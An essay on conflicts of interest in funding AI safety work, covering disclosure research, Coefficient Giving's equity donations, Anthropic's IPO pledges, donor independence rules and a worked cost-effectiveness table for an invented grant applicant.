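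Disclosing a conflict of interest can even backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Where possible, an adviser with a conflict of interest should therefore step aside rather than just disclose it.

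In October 2026 Coefficient Giving went further than disclosure. By default, it will now give the shares it receives when it invests in AI safety or biosecurity companies directly to the Against Malaria Foundation. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, the foundation of its main donors, will normally keep a stake. The aim is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work credibly independent, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

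Suppose Coefficient owned shares in a company that audits AI systems, and it also funded research recommending that governments make audits compulsory. It would profit if governments agreed. Giving the shares away would remove that profit, but Coefficient would lose whatever it could have earned from them and spent on grants.

Coefficient may still have some indirect interest in the shares. It has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years, so if the shares did well, it could give the charity less cash and spend the difference elsewhere. A promise not to do so would remove that interest. The words "by default" also allow exceptions, which Coefficient could publish.

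A funder or evaluator can also protect its judgment by limiting its dependence on any one donor. GiveWell (2017) describes a rule that Coefficient and Good Ventures can supply at most 20% of GiveWell's operating expenses, so GiveWell could survive a serious disagreement with them. The cap doesn't cover the much larger sums that Coefficient gives to the charities GiveWell recommends, so GiveWell still has some reason to keep Coefficient's approval.

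### When the money comes from AI shares

Giving away its own shares does not change where Coefficient's future donors get their money. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, and it expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and predicts that it will be one of two main vehicles for the new money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

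Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026) reports that the company has a valuation of $1.5 trillion and has pledged 5% of its shares, and that its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

Pledging shares to charity does not remove the conflict of interest. Suppose a donor holds $1 billion in AI shares and will give away 80%. A safety law that cut the share price by 10% would cost the donor's charities $80 million. Even a donor who does not want to be rich therefore has a reason to hope the law is unnecessary. At Anthropic's valuation, the company's 5% pledge is worth $75 billion, and a 10% fall in the share price would reduce that by $7.5 billion.

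The pressure is not the same for every kind of work:

| Work a donor might fund | Likely effect on an AI company's shares |
|---|---|
| Technical research that the company can use | Raises them, if it makes products safer to sell |
| Safety tests and standards | Could go either way, since they reassure customers but may delay releases |
| Liability laws, or limits on training powerful systems | Lowers them |
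| Investigations of the company's own conduct or power | Lowers them, and may help its rivals |
| Protection against pandemics | Little direct effect |

Donors who own shares in AI companies could come to favour technical research over restrictions, and worry more about criminals misusing AI than about AI companies gaining too much power, without deciding to protect those shares. Applicants would learn which proposals succeed and write more of them. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, has an AI resilience team led by one of the company's co-founders. Manifund lists that team's priorities as biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effect on young people. The list leaves out limits on AI companies, as one would expect if a conflict of interest had shaped it, but a disinterested funder could have chosen the same priorities.

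Other causes can produce the same pattern. American law restricts what private foundations can spend on lobbying, so even a foundation with no AI shares would lean towards research. Donors can also act against their financial interests. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, yet his priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. One donor's example can't show how most will behave, but it shows that owning shares doesn't determine a donor's priorities.

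Share prices also affect how much money is available. TNW points out that a sharp fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for examining AI companies, and argues that the need for scrutiny would grow at the same time. That is possible, since companies short of cash might cut safety work, but a crash might also slow the development of dangerous systems. Either way, donors who want to protect safety work from the market could sell some shares early and set aside several years' funding.

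Redwood Research's part in investigating the Hugging Face attack is an example of scrutiny with outside funding. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers. Coefficient, which supports Redwood, got most of its money from Facebook shares.

The Astralis Foundation has a stricter rule. Manifund reports that Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. It has well over a dozen donors, none dominant. Those companies and their employees therefore can't threaten to withdraw donations if Astralis funds work that hurts the companies. This matters because Astralis is considering grants for company oversight.

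But the rule, as Manifund describes it, covers companies and employees, not outside investors in AI, who could have as much to lose from regulation as an employee. It also doesn't remove other motives, since donors who fear AI may want to hear that it is dangerous. Astralis's grantees can still take AI money from other funders or hope for jobs at AI companies. Astralis plans to give $100 million in 2026, only about 5% of what the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give, so most of the field will work under other rules.

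### How the checks fail

**Most of the named reviewers work in the field they assess.** Manifund names four members of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's outside panel, and three of them work at AI safety organisations (the Center for AI Safety, CHAI and FAR AI). They know the subject but are unlikely to question whether the whole field deserves the money. A funder can let a known critic choose one of the reviewers, or pick reviewers at random from a list that both the funder and the critic accept.

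**The funder invites criticism and ignores it.** The fund asked the same panel to review 30 to 35 proposed grants without giving it a veto, which is reasonable because the money belongs to other people. But a funder could run such a panel for years without ever changing its mind. It should answer each serious objection in writing and publish how many decisions the objections changed.

**A funder can bias its decision by checking only the estimates that disappoint it.** Suppose it accepts every estimate that is better than expected, but orders a second one, and uses that instead, whenever the first is disappointing. If honest estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three, the ones it uses will be about one and a half times too favourable on average, even if nobody cheats. The funder can prevent this by deciding which estimates to check before seeing them. Funders who dislike extinction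 claims can make the same mistake in reverse, by demanding more evidence for a high risk than for a low one.

### Questions for the invented applicant

The costs per expected life in this table count only people alive today. Each cost results from changing one thing about the original request, which claimed $1,250. The funder will pay at most $5,500.

| Question | Answer that should change the decision |
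|---|---|
| Does the 1% refer to extinction? | It refers to a catastrophe that would kill everyone one time in ten, so the cost is $6,600 |
| What do people outside the field estimate? | Less than about 0.23%, which takes the cost above $5,500 |
| What would lower your own estimate? | Nothing that anyone could observe, so the funder should give the estimate no weight |
| Does "one part in 10,000" allow for failure? | No, and a 20% chance of any effect, with nearly even odds of harm, takes the cost to about $19,000 |
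| What would your staff do without this grant? | All but a fifth would do equally useful work on the same hazard, so the cost is $6,250 |
| Who has turned you down, and may we call them? | Several funders found the same technical flaw, or the applicant won't let the funder call |
| What will you have achieved in 18 months, and how likely is it? | The applicant won't say, so the funder should pay in stages or not at all |
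| Who gains if we approve this? | One of the funder's advisers, who should step aside while someone else repeats the estimate |

The funder should consider the answers together before deciding. The cost rises from $1,250 to about $4,200 if outsiders estimate the risk at 0.3%, or to $2,500 if half the staff would have done equally useful work elsewhere. Either cost is acceptable, but if both conditions hold, the cost is about $8,300 and the funder should decline.

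For a funder who counts future generations and expects a 1% risk in every later century, the same two answers would raise the cost from $10 to only about $67, so neither would change the decision. The question about failure still could, because if the project is more likely to do harm than good, counting more people makes the expected harm larger.
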